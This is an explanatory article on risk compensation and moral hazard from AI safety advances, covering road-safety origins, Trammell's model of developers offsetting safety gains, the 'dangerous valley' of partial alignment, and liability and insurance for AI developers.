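# Risk compensation and moral hazard from AI safety advances

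## What are risk compensation and moral hazard in AI safety?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk with something once it becomes less likely to cause harm. Suppose a company has trained a model that knows enough biology to help students with their coursework and perhaps to help someone make a pathogen, so the company keeps it in-house. Its engineers then build a better misuse filter, a program that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones, and the managers decide to sell access to the model. Each request is now less likely to cause harm, but the public sends millions of requests where it previously sent none, and a few dangerous ones will get past the filter. Whether the filter makes the world safer overall depends on how good it is and how much the company releases because of it.

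If the company had planned to release the model anyway, the filter simply improves safety, because it replaced no caution. Risk compensation can occur only where a developer shows some restraint, which is the gap between what it deploys and what it would deploy if safety were no concern.

The filter is one example of a safety advance, meaning any safeguard, evaluation method or alignment technique that would lower the risk of an AI system if nobody changed how they built or used it. A safeguard, such as the filter, is added around the model. An evaluation tests the model, for example by measuring before release whether it can break into a computer network. An alignment technique changes the model itself so that it does what its developers intend. In one common technique, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones they preferred. Evaluations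 fit the definition a little awkwardly, since a test doesn't reduce risk until someone acts on the result. Repairing a fault that the test found is part of the advance, while releasing a more powerful model because the test went well is a response to it.

### Where the idea came from

The idea developed in road safety. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) reprints a passage from the late 1930s on better brakes. According to the passage, better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance, but the driver soon learns the new distance and leaves the same relative margin as before.

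Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the idea famous, and economists still call risk compensation the Peltzman effect. In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windshield that resists penetration, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. His 1975 paper concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

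Peltzman explained this as a trade-off between arriving alive and arriving soon. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the person wearing it, so some drivers give up part of that protection by driving faster. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he described the result as more accidents, each tending to do less harm, with the number of drivers killed unchanged. A rebuttal, *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, instead describes his claim as fewer deaths inside cars, cancelled out by more deaths among people outside them, such as pedestrians. Peltzman now calls the study primitive and says he would make an undergraduate redo it. He says his critics accept that drivers respond but argue about how much. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984), for instance, found a response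 much smaller than the engineering gain.

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, went much further. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the population's "target level of risk", the amount of risk people will accept in return for what they get from taking it. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), part of a reference work on occupational safety, compares the theory to a thermostat. Road users speed up if the road feels safer than they require and slow down if it feels too dangerous. Their behaviour affects the number of accidents, which in turn affects how dangerous the road feels, and they adjust again. Opening a window cools a house only until the heating catches up. Similarly, in Wilde's theory, the accident rate changes permanently only if the level of risk people accept changes.

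John Adams, a geographer at University College London, argued in his book *Risk* that everyone has a "risk thermostat" set to the level of risk they will accept. In his view, if a safety measure doesn't change that setting, people will change their behaviour in ways that restore the old level of risk. For example, when engineers straighten a bend in a road, motorists drive faster.

Peltzman and Wilde predict different things. Peltzman's reasoning doesn't specify how much of a safety gain drivers will offset, so it might be a tenth, all of it, or more. Wilde's theory predicts that they will offset all of it in the long run, at least as measured by accidents per hour on the road or per head of population. If AI companies behaved as Wilde thought drivers did, no filter would lower the risk for long, and the only thing worth working on would be how much risk the companies will accept. That seems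 a strong assumption, because Wilde's theory depends on feedback from accidents, and a company worried about a catastrophe that has never happened has no accident rate to respond to.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the harm. McCaffrey (2016), in *The Morals of Moral Hazard*, traces the term to nineteenth-century insurers, who worried that people with fire policies would burn down their property or take less care to prevent fires. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, give the example of an owner who declines to install an expensive fire protection system because the building is insured. Moral hazard doesn't require an insurance policy. The economist Frank Knight, whom McCaffrey quotes, found it wherever there is "the assumption by one person of the consequences of another person's decisions".

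Companies can face moral hazard too. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Hazard*, some experts contend that BP drilled the risky Deepwater Horizon well partly because a 1990 law capped its liability for damages from a spill at $75 million. An AI developer would be similarly tempted to take risks if the law capped its liability for a disaster, or if the developer expected the government to pay for the clean-up.

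Risk compensation is taking more risk because a safety measure has reduced the danger, while moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. A developer's expected loss from one release is *p* × *H* × *s*, where *p* is the chance of a disaster, *H* is the damage it would do, and *s* is the share of the damage that the developer pays for. If *p* is 2 percent, *H* is $1 billion and *s* is 1, the developer expects to lose $20 million. A filter that halves *p* reduces this to $10 million, and so does a law that halves *s* by making taxpayers cover half the damage. Suppose the developer responds to either change by making two releases instead of one. The total expected damage, including the taxpayers' share, is then $20 million with the filter, the same as before, but $40 million with the law.

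With the filter, the expected damage to everybody is $10 million per release, so two releases bring the total back to the original $20 million. With the taxpayer guarantee, each release still has an expected damage of $20 million, so two releases bring the total to $40 million. Under moral hazard, all of the extra risk adds to the total because there is no safety improvement to offset it, as there is with risk compensation.

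Risk compensation and moral hazard can easily occur together. If a developer already bears only a small share of the harm, a modest safety advance is enough to make release look profitable. This can create a "dangerous valley", a level of safety high enough to make deployment profitable for the developer but too low to make it beneficial for society.

Writers often use "moral hazard" to cover both moral hazard and risk compensation, especially in the debate over geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet or removing carbon from the air. There, "moral hazard" usually refers to the fear that geoengineering will make people less willing to cut emissions. Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, treats the two concepts as related but separate. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, suggest that "moral hazard" may be the wrong name for much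 of what it is used to describe, since often no higher authority is shielding anyone from the consequences.

### Two things that look similar

Crowding out means that one party does less safety work because another does more. For example, a university group might publish a free tool that detects attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and a company might respond by closing its own team that worked on the problem. The gain in safety is then smaller than expected, even though the company has not released anything new or given its models more freedom. A cap on releases would not prevent this, but a rule that companies must keep up their own safety work might.

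Some safety research also directly makes models more capable. Training a model on people's preferences makes it less likely to produce something harmful and better at following instructions, so the product is more useful. One way to distinguish this from risk compensation is to imagine a company that doesn't care about safety. It would still adopt the training method to improve its product, but it could not respond to the safety gain by taking more risks, because concern about safety had never limited the risks it took.

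### The offset share

The offset share is the part of an expected risk reduction that changed behaviour takes back:

offset share = 1 − (actual reduction ÷ reduction expected with behaviour unchanged)

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious incident over a year, and engineers expect a new safeguard to cut this to 4 percent. The company then gives the model to more customers, and the risk falls only to 7 percent. The wider release has offset 3 of the expected 6 percentage points of reduction, so the offset share is 50 percent.

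If the risk had fallen to 4 percent as expected, the offset share would be 0. If it had stayed at 10 percent, the offset share would be 100 percent, and the safeguard would not have reduced the risk. An offset share above 100 percent is a backfire, meaning that the total risk rises after the safety advance. If the risk had risen to 13 percent, for example, it would have gone up 3 points instead of down 6, and the offset share would be 150 percent. The offset share can also be negative if a precaution makes people more careful in other ways. Jebari and colleagues mention a sea wall that might do this by reminding people of climate change whenever they see it.

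The denominator has to be the reduction the safeguard would have delivered if nobody had changed their behaviour, which is hard to estimate because nobody observes that counterfactual. If the engineers were too optimistic, and the safeguard would only ever have brought the risk down to 7 percent, then none of the 3 missing points are due to behaviour and the true offset share is zero. Over-optimism can also cause compensation by giving managers a false sense of security, but the safeguard's weakness and people's response to the safeguard are separate quantities.

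The answer also depends on what one counts. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a hypothetical new cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette as the old kind. Per cigarette, the gain is complete and the offset share is 0. But smokers who had limited their smoking only for their health now smoke twice as much, so per smoker the offset share is 100 percent. Fewer people quit and more people start, so deaths from smoking rise across the population, which is a backfire. (The entry, which explains Wilde's theory, adds that people then give up other unhealthy habits until the overall death rate returns to its previous level.) The same problem arises with misuse filters. A company that reports the proportion of dangerous requests its filter blocks is reporting the equivalent of the per-cigarette figure, which would stay the same however many more people the company let use the model.

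### Who could compensate, and how

The company that makes a safety advance can respond to it most directly, by releasing a model sooner, selling it to more people, or skipping a slower precaution such as a month of outside testing. This applies most to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because the models they might otherwise hold back are the most dangerous.

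AI developers' customers can also respond to safety advances by taking more risk, even if the developers do not. A firm that has come to trust its AI coding assistant may let it alter live systems with no engineer checking the changes. Granting a system more autonomy is probably the closest AI equivalent to driving faster with a seat belt on, because the person who feels protected also takes the extra risk.

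Rival firms can copy a published technique and release models they had thought too risky, so the extra risk comes from companies that did none of the research. Governments can delay a law on AI testing because the industry seems to have the problem under control, or spend less on defences outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Climate policy has a well-developed version of this last worry. Lin lists ways the mere prospect of geoengineering might weaken other efforts, including by reducing political and financial support for cutting emissions.

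None of these responses is necessarily a mistake, because people usually take more risk to gain something. An article in Times Higher Education sets out a model in which taking more risks brings, on average, both greater rewards and greater losses. In the example above, the risk ended at 7 percent instead of 4 because the company took on more customers. If those customers are hospitals that now catch cancers earlier, the extra 3 percentage points of risk may have been worth it. Even an offset share of 100 percent can leave people better off, because they gain more benefits while facing the same danger as before. Reynolds argues in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation* that cutting emissions less because geoengineering is available could still bring a net benefit to people and the environment.

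The offset share measures only risk, so analysts must separately estimate the value of the extra use and identify who receives it. A driver who speeds because he has a seat belt gets the shorter journey and bears much of the danger. When a company releases a model because the model has a better filter, the company collects the revenue and its customers get to use the model, but a pathogen made with the model's help could kill people who never used it.

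## When does a safer technology lead one developer to take more risk?

Peltzman's reasoning left open how much of a safety gain people would offset by taking more risk. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) works out an answer for the simplest case, in which a single developer decides how far to push a dangerous technology. Using AI as the running example, he shows that even a perfectly rational developer may offset more than the entire safety gain. The result depends mainly on how much the developer values life without the technology and how much fear of a disaster is holding it back. Trammell says he doesn't know whether the effect is large or small in AI.

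### Trammell's model

People outside the company do some amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then chooses a level of capability, *C*, which covers both how powerful its AI is and how widely the company deploys it. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe straight away, such as human extinction, or turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe, which Trammell calls the probability of survival, is

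*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*)

where e is about 2.718. If *C* is zero, survival is certain. Raising *C* makes survival less likely, and raising *S* makes it more likely. Only the ratio of the two matters, so one unit of capability with two units of safety work is exactly as dangerous as two units of capability with four of safety work.

If the AI turns out to be safe, the developer gets a utility of *C* + *k*. Utility is economists' measure of how much someone values an outcome, and here a catastrophe counts as zero. So *k* is how much more the people at the company value life without the AI than a catastrophe. Trammell defines one unit of capability, *C*, as whatever improvement adds one unit to their utility.

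A commenter objected that any capability above zero carries some risk in the formula, even though some uses of AI clearly threaten nobody's survival. Trammell replied that *C* = 0 can stand for the most capable AI that poses no risk of catastrophe. Then *k* is the value of life with only harmless AI, and this value may be quite high.

The developer's expected utility is the probability of survival times the utility it gets if it survives:

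e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A small increase in *C* raises the second factor by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) for each unit added, and lowers the first factor by a proportion of 1/*S*. The developer keeps adding capability while the gain is larger than the loss, and stops when they are equal. That happens when *C* + *k* = *S*, or

*C* = *S* − *k*

Calculus gives the same answer. The derivative of expected utility with respect to *C* is e^(−*C*/*S*) × (1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*), which is zero at the same point. If *S* is smaller than *k*, even the first bit of capability costs more in risk than it is worth, so the developer chooses *C* = 0. Otherwise, putting *S* − *k* in place of *C* in the survival formula gives

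*P* = e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*))

If *k* is zero, *S* drops out of this formula, and the probability of survival is e^(−1), or 37 percent, however much safety work anyone does. People at such a company think life without AI is as bad as extinction. They double capability whenever safety work doubles, so the offset share is 100 percent.

If *k* is above zero, people at the company would rather live without the AI than die from it. Trammell presumes this is the usual case. The risk is zero while *S* is below *k*. Once *S* exceeds *k*, further increases shrink *k*/*S* and lower the probability of survival, so safety work backfires. The risk climbs towards 63 percent as *S* becomes very large.

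Safety work raises the probability of survival only if *k* is below zero, which means that people at the company think life without AI is worse than the catastrophe. Even then, the developer's response offsets most of the gain. With *k* = −1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 lowers the risk from 78 to 71 percent. If the developer had left *C* unchanged, the risk would have fallen to 53 percent, so the offset share is about 75 percent.

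### A worked example

Suppose *k* is 1 and *S* is 2. The developer chooses *C* = 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39 percent. Researchers outside the company then double *S* to 4. If the developer kept *C* at 1, the risk would fall to 1 − e^(−1/4), or 22 percent. But the developer now chooses *C* = 3, which makes the risk 1 − e^(−3/4), or 53 percent. The risk has risen by 13 percentage points instead of falling by 17, so the offset share is about 178 percent.

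The developer's choice is correct by its own standards. Its expected utility was 1.21 before the safety work. Keeping *C* at 1 would have raised this to 1.56, but moving *C* to 3 raises it to 1.89. The developer accepts a much lower chance of survival because survival is now worth twice as much to it.

Capability triples when safety work doubles because *k* is fixed. Doubling *S* halves the proportional loss of survival from each extra unit of capability, so the developer raises *C* until *C* + *k* has doubled, from 2 to 4. Since *k* stays at 1, *C* rises from 1 to 3. If *k* were 0, *C* would only double and the risk would stay the same.

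A higher *k* lowers the developer's risk at any given level of safety work. If *k* were 1.5 instead of 1, the developer would choose *C* = 0.5 at *S* = 2, and the risk would be 22 percent instead of 39. But it would also have more caution to give up as *S* rose. At *S* = 4 it would choose *C* = 2.5, and the risk would more than double, to 46 percent.

### Why safety work makes capability cheaper

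Trammell explains the result with the example of a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If farmers find a better way to grow carrots, carrots become cheaper and she will probably buy more of them. She may also buy more potatoes if she likes a certain mix in her stew and has money left over, or she may replace some potatoes with carrots if the two are much the same to her.

In the model, capability is the carrots and survival is the potatoes. When *S* doubles, the developer can have twice as much capability at the same probability of survival, which is like halving the price of carrots rather than lowering the price of potatoes. Trammell therefore compares safety work to carrot-farming technology, which a government should fund if it wants people to have more carrots.

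When a safety advance lets the developer gain capability by giving up less survival, its response depends on *k*. If *k* = 0, the developer values the two goods only in combination, as *P* × *C*. With these preferences, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, it chooses the same level of survival however much it must give up for each unit of capability. If *k* is above zero, survival also has some value without capability. This makes the two goods closer substitutes, so the developer responds to the advance by choosing more capability and less survival.

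The price argument doesn't depend entirely on one formula. Safety work cannot improve survival when there is no dangerous capability, because survival is already certain. It can only help a developer that takes some risk, so on average its benefit has to grow as capability rises from zero.

But the benefit of safety work does not have to keep growing with capability. Suppose, in the worked example, that the new safety work helps only with systems up to *C* = 1. It might be a filter that catches dangerous biology questions put to today's models but that a stronger model could easily evade. Staying at *C* = 1 now gives the developer an expected utility of 1.56, while anything more capable gives it less than 1.21, so it stays. The risk falls from 39 to 22 percent, and the developer offsets none of the gain. The safety work has made survival more likely at the capability the developer had already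 chosen, without reducing the added risk of building something more capable.

### The ceiling on capability

So far, the developer could always gain from more capability if safety allowed. Trammell considers this unrealistic, because at any given time more capability and wider deployment cost more, and at some point they stop being worth the money even if perfectly safe. He therefore adds a ceiling, the level of *C* the developer would choose if safety were no concern. The distance between *C* and this ceiling is the developer's restraint.

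The table applies Trammell's formulas with *k* = 1, first without a ceiling and then with a ceiling of 3.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability, no ceiling | Risk, no ceiling | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Risk, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 2 | 49% | 2 | 49% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 6 | 5 | 57% | 3 | 39% |
| 12 | 11 | 60% | 3 | 22% |
| 30 | 29 | 62% | 3 | 10% |

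With the ceiling, risk rises until *S* reaches 4 and then falls slowly. Beyond that point the developer has all the capability it wants, so extra safety work makes the same system safer. Risk returns to 39 percent, its level at *S* = 2, only when *S* reaches 6. It falls to 22 percent, the level it would have had at *S* = 4 if the developer had not responded, only when *S* reaches 12.

A developer's offset share can therefore vary widely over time, even if its preferences don't change. The share is 178 percent as *S* rises from 2 to 4, zero from 4 to 12, and about 45 percent over the full range. Two studies of the same technology could correctly reach different results, with one finding a backfire from early safety work and the other finding no response to later work.

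Trammell illustrates the rise and fall with aircraft. He argues that if planes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. So the early safety improvements probably increased the number of crashes, by making flying worth the risk. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Airlines couldn't offset much of this because there is little to gain from flying recklessly, which Trammell suggests would make tickets slightly cheaper and save a few minutes on the safety video.

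The aircraft case fits the rising part of the curve better than the falling part. Trammell counts total crashes in the first half of the example and crashes per flight in the second. Crashes per flight could fall while total crashes kept rising, because people were flying more. In the model, *C* includes how widely the developer deploys the technology, so total crashes is the relevant figure.

Trammell also compares heroin with alcohol. People use heroin much less, apparently because it is so dangerous and not because it is less enjoyable, so its use could rise a lot if it became safer. He thinks that if heroin were as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does today. He offers no data for this thought experiment. Heroin is also illegal, which keeps use down, although Trammell notes that the law is largely a response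 to the danger. The same reasoning would explain why racing drivers, who can win by going slightly faster, seem to offset more of a safety improvement than ordinary motorists do.

In the table, the developer's response stops abruptly at *S* = 4, which Trammell finds suspicious. He would expect planes that were 1 percent safer to lead to slightly more flying or slightly more carelessness, even now. The abrupt stop comes from measuring capability in utility. Close to the ceiling, a real improvement in the technology adds almost nothing to the developer's utility but still adds risk, so a sensible developer would stop a little short of it. A safety advance could then always reduce the developer's restraint, but only slightly.

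Measuring capability in utility also means that a developer can look very restrained and still be close to its ceiling. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a different model, in which AI companies head for a fixed endpoint, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and choose only how fast to get there. In one version, a common rule sets the same pace for all of them to maximise their joint payoff, so they behave much like a single developer. They devote only 0.06 percent of their computing power to capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed, and take 69 months to reach the endpoint instead of 18.

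Gan then doubles the amount of protection that safety research produces. The companies respond by raising the research share to 1.96 percent, more than thirty times its previous level. This shortens the time to arrival to about 40 months, according to the paper's formula. The risk of catastrophe still falls from 5.8 to 3.5 percent, so there is no backfire.

The companies in Gan's model use a tiny part of the computing power they could use, but they would gain little from using more. They will reach the same endpoint anyway, and the model discounts the future by only a quarter of a percent a month, so arriving after 18 months instead of 69 makes the prize worth only about 14 percent more. In Trammell's example, by contrast, going from *C* = 1 to the ceiling of 3 doubles the developer's utility. The ceiling may not be the only reason for the different result, because Gan's model differs in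 other ways, notably that slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. Gan's figures are also illustrative, since the main one, a 75 percent risk at full speed, comes from the judgment of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

### Why time lags matter

In Trammell's model, the developer responds to safety work immediately. He contrasts this with a version in which the developer chooses *C* before outsiders add safety work, so there is no compensation. Reality lies between the two, since developers respond to safety work but take time to do so. Until they respond, the risk is lower than before.

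Suppose the risks in the worked example are yearly chances of a disaster that society can recover from, so they can be added up over several years. Safety work doubles, and the developer takes three years to move from *C* = 1 to *C* = 3. The risk is 22 percent a year for three years and 53 percent a year after that. Over the first five years it averages 34 percent, compared with 39 percent without the safety work, and the offset share is 71 percent, compared with 178 percent with no lag. But the lag only postpones the backfire, since the average risk over ten years is about 44 percent, higher than without the safety work.

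A researcher who measured the effect after two years would find that the safety work had been as effective as its designers hoped and that the developer had offset none of the benefit. Trammell makes the same point about AI researchers who conclude that there is no compensation because they see no speed-up in the month after they publish a safety paper. He also applies it to cars. Drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer, perhaps by seeing fewer injured friends or more advertisements about safety features, and governments need time to change speed limits. He thinks this delay is one reason many studies find little or no compensation.

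That warning is fair, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since anyone who finds no compensation can be told to wait longer. It would help to say in advance how long the lag should be. In AI, the lag probably depends on what the developer has to do to respond. A company that has trained a model and is only waiting for a better filter can respond within days. One that has to train a new model may need many months, though it can start early if it expects the safeguard.

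### How much depends on the model's assumptions

The most doubtful part of the model is the survival formula. Trammell admits that choosing one particular formula loses a lot of generality, but says the results carry over to any formula in which more safety work allows more capability at the same risk. That effect does hold in his example, *P* = *S*/(*C* + *S*), where doubling *S* still lets the developer double *C* at the same risk, but the rest of the result doesn't carry over.

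With this formula, expected utility is *S* × (*C* + *k*)/(*C* + *S*). If *S* is above *k*, this always rises with *C*, so the developer raises *C* as far as it can. With *k* = 1 and a ceiling of 3, it deploys nothing dangerous until *S* passes 1, then jumps to the ceiling, at a risk of about 75 percent. After that, every improvement in safety lowers the risk. Going from *S* = 2 to *S* = 4, which produced the backfire in the worked example, now cuts the risk from 60 to 43 percent, with no increase in *C* to offset the gain. Risk still rises and then falls as safety improves, but the whole rise happens in a single step.

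Another formula, which Trammell tries in the comments, behaves more like the original. With *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* = 0, the developer chooses *C* = √(*S*/3) and the probability of survival is two-thirds whatever *S* is, so compensation is again exactly complete. With *k* = 1, the same formula produces a backfire, as the risk rises from 15 percent at *S* = 2 to 19 percent at *S* = 4, an offset share of about 151 percent. The possibility of a backfire is therefore fairly robust, but its size and the point at which it happens depend heavily on a curve that nobody has measured.

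Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether a real developer is at the equivalent of *S* = 2 on the curve, where more safety work would raise the risk, or *S* = 12, where it would lower it.

Trammell also leaves the developer's own safety work out of the model, to separate risk compensation from crowding out.

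Judging from the model, outside safety work is likely to crowd out the developer's own once the developer has reached its capability ceiling. Before that point, outside work makes the developer's own safety work slightly more worthwhile, because each gain in safety lets it use more capability. In the example with a ceiling of 3, raising *S* from 2 to 3 adds about 0.33 to the developer's expected utility and raising it from 3 to 4 adds about 0.35, but raising it from 12 to 13 adds only 0.06.

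A company's own safety work also takes resources away from its other work. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, so more safety research means slower progress or less service. Either would count as lower *C* in Trammell's terms. Safety work that uses a company's own resources therefore partly restrains the company, while a technique it gets free from a university does not.

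The developer in Trammell's model has no rivals, knows the true risk and fully accounts for the catastrophe in its decisions. Trammell expects risk compensation to be a bigger worry in an arms race.

Although safety improvements can backfire in Trammell's basic model, he thinks compensation is probably only partial in most cases. People who have measured the effects of safety improvements have usually found some benefit. He attributes this to lags and to the conditions for a backfire not holding, especially the condition that people are far from the ceiling.

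### Do AI developers hold back enough for this to matter?

One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that AI developers met this condition. The commenter thought they were not holding back much for safety's sake and perhaps never would, in which case the world would go "full steam ahead until it gets death or glory". Safety work would then be straightforwardly good. In the example with a ceiling of 3, this is the part of the table where *S* is less than 4.

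The commenter accepted that developers might become more cautious later, and that earlier safety work might then make them less cautious. But the main danger in that case could be the developer least worried about the risk, who would go ahead while the others waited. Much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which would make such an outlier less likely. Trammell welcomed this point and said that concern about compensation could be a reason to keep safety work focused on helping people agree about the risks.

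Restraint can also come from outside the developer's calculations. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats capability restraint as a separate factor, alongside safety progress and risk evaluation. In Trammell's model, restraint results only from the developer weighing *C* against *P*, so it shrinks whenever safety improves. If a law or an agreement held *C* at 1, raising safety work from 2 to 4 would cut the risk to 22 percent.

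Trammell largely agreed that fear of disaster was not keeping developers far below the ceiling in 2024, because AI systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. He thought there was a good chance that this would change if developers could build systems that promised utopia but carried a large risk of catastrophe.

In the model, that amounts to raising the ceiling. Suppose safety work *S* is 12 and the ceiling is 3, so the risk is 22 percent and any further safety work reduces it. If a breakthrough then raises the ceiling to 20, the developer raises *C* to 11 and the risk rises to 60 percent. This increase is not risk compensation, since safety hasn't improved. But the developer is now well below its ceiling again, so it will use every further gain in safety to increase capability until *S* reaches 21.

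## What changes when others bear the harm?

The developer in Trammell's model weighs the full harm of a catastrophe. Real developers bear only part of the harm their systems could do, so a safety advance can lead to a release that is sensible for the developer but bad for society.

### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) considers an AI system that would be very profitable but might cause a large accident or help someone do serious harm. If the system is badly aligned, a disaster is so likely that even a selfish developer keeps it in-house. If it is very well aligned, the developer releases it and a disaster is unlikely. The danger is greatest in between, where the system is aligned well enough for a selfish developer to release it but not well enough to make a disaster unlikely.

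Suppose the developer gains 10 by deploying the system and loses 20 if there is a disaster. Society as a whole, including the developer, gains 15 and loses 1,000. The developer deploys if the chance of a disaster is below 50 percent (10/20), but society benefits only if it is below 1.5 percent (15/1,000).

| Risk of disaster | Developer's expected payoff from deploying | Does it deploy? | Society's expected payoff |
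|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | No | 0 |
| 20% | +6 | Yes | −185 |
| 1% | +9.8 | Yes | +5 |

A safety advance that cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent therefore leaves society 185 worse off, while a further cut to 1 percent leaves it slightly better off than it was at 60 percent. Whether the research helps society depends on how far it goes. A single advance that cut the risk from 60 to 1 percent would avoid the intermediate loss.

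The offset share can't be calculated here. In this example, the system poses no risk while it stays in-house, so making it safer would reduce the risk by zero if nobody changed their behaviour, and the formula would divide by that zero. Payoffs are a better measure when a safety advance leads to a first release.

The valley exists because the developer gets two-thirds of the gain but bears only a fiftieth of the loss. It would close if the developer's own loss were about 667, since 10 divided by 667 is 1.5 percent. If the developer had to bear the full 1,000, it would deploy only if the risk were below 1 percent, which is slightly too cautious because other people get a third of the gain.

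Guest and colleagues point out that a developer may also hold back a badly aligned system because it isn't useful. Making the system reliable enough to sell could still move society into the valley, though not through risk compensation. They add that a capable model might be dangerous before release, so the same problem can arise when a company decides whether to start or continue training.

### Firms that cannot pay for the damage

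A developer's loss can be so small partly because a company can't pay out more than it has, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other property. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if its assets are too small to compensate its victims fully. A company with $50 billion in assets that does $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 5 percent of it.

Because of this cap, safeguards that limit the damage from a disaster are less likely to encourage a judgment-proof developer to take risks than safeguards that make a disaster less likely. Suppose a safeguard halves the damage from a disaster, from $1 trillion to $500 billion, but leaves the chance of one unchanged. The company would still lose its $50 billion, so it would have no new reason to take risks, and society would keep the whole benefit. But the company would also have no financial reason to pay for the safeguard. If the safeguard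 instead halved the chance of a disaster, the company's expected loss would halve too, and it might deploy more.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI developers could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. He was less sure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which might be able to raise the money from investors.

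Those judgments used figures from around mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, and they have dated quickly. By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to go public. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies have the cash to buy billions of dollars of cover. But their potential liabilities have grown too, and specialist insurers told the newspaper that these could reach tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars for the largest companies.

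*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommended compulsory insurance partly to overcome judgment-proofness, which the legal scholar Gabriel Weil also treats as central. Trout has since concluded, to his surprise, that it is not the industry's main problem. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He gives more weight to competition and to overconfident founders.

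A gut feeling about two executives is weak evidence, but the arithmetic supports his view if the gain is large enough. If the developer in the example gained 100 instead of 10, it would deploy however likely a disaster was, whether it stood to lose 20 or 80.

### Insurance

Insurance moves some of the loss from the developer to the insurer, and its effect on caution depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the insurer agrees to pay 15 of the developer's loss of 20. If the premium matches the risk, the developer pays 15*p* for cover and expects to lose another 5*p* itself. The total is still 20*p*, so the developer deploys only when *p* is below 50 percent. If the premium is a flat fee that the developer has already paid, it weighs an expected loss of only 5*p* against a gain of 10, so it deploys however dangerous the system is. Neither kind of premium makes the developer pay for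 the other 980 that society loses.

An insurer can match the premium to the risk only if it knows what precautions its customer takes. Trout lists the usual methods, which include inspecting the customer, refusing cover to careless firms and leaving the customer to pay part of each claim. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) recommends putting quality requirements into the contract. These methods often fail. Trout cites strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance, and research finding that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help clients hide damning information. He is more hopeful about insurers that cover rare disasters, because they have to check on their customers without waiting for a run of claims.

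Most insurance for AI is probably closer to the flat fee now. The broker Aon estimates that over 90 percent of insured AI risks are "silent", according to Hindustan Times, meaning they fall under ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI. An insurer that didn't have AI in mind when it set the premium is unlikely to have charged more for reckless use. A firm that lets an AI agent alter live systems unsupervised may pay the same premium as a firm whose engineers check every change.

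Some insurers have started trying to avoid covering harm from AI. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry could handle one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by the same fault at one AI provider.

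Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, then produced three optional exclusions for generative AI, dated January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the forms' definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create content such as text, images or code. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Carrier Management (2026). In July 2026, a Verisk executive who helped write the forms still didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

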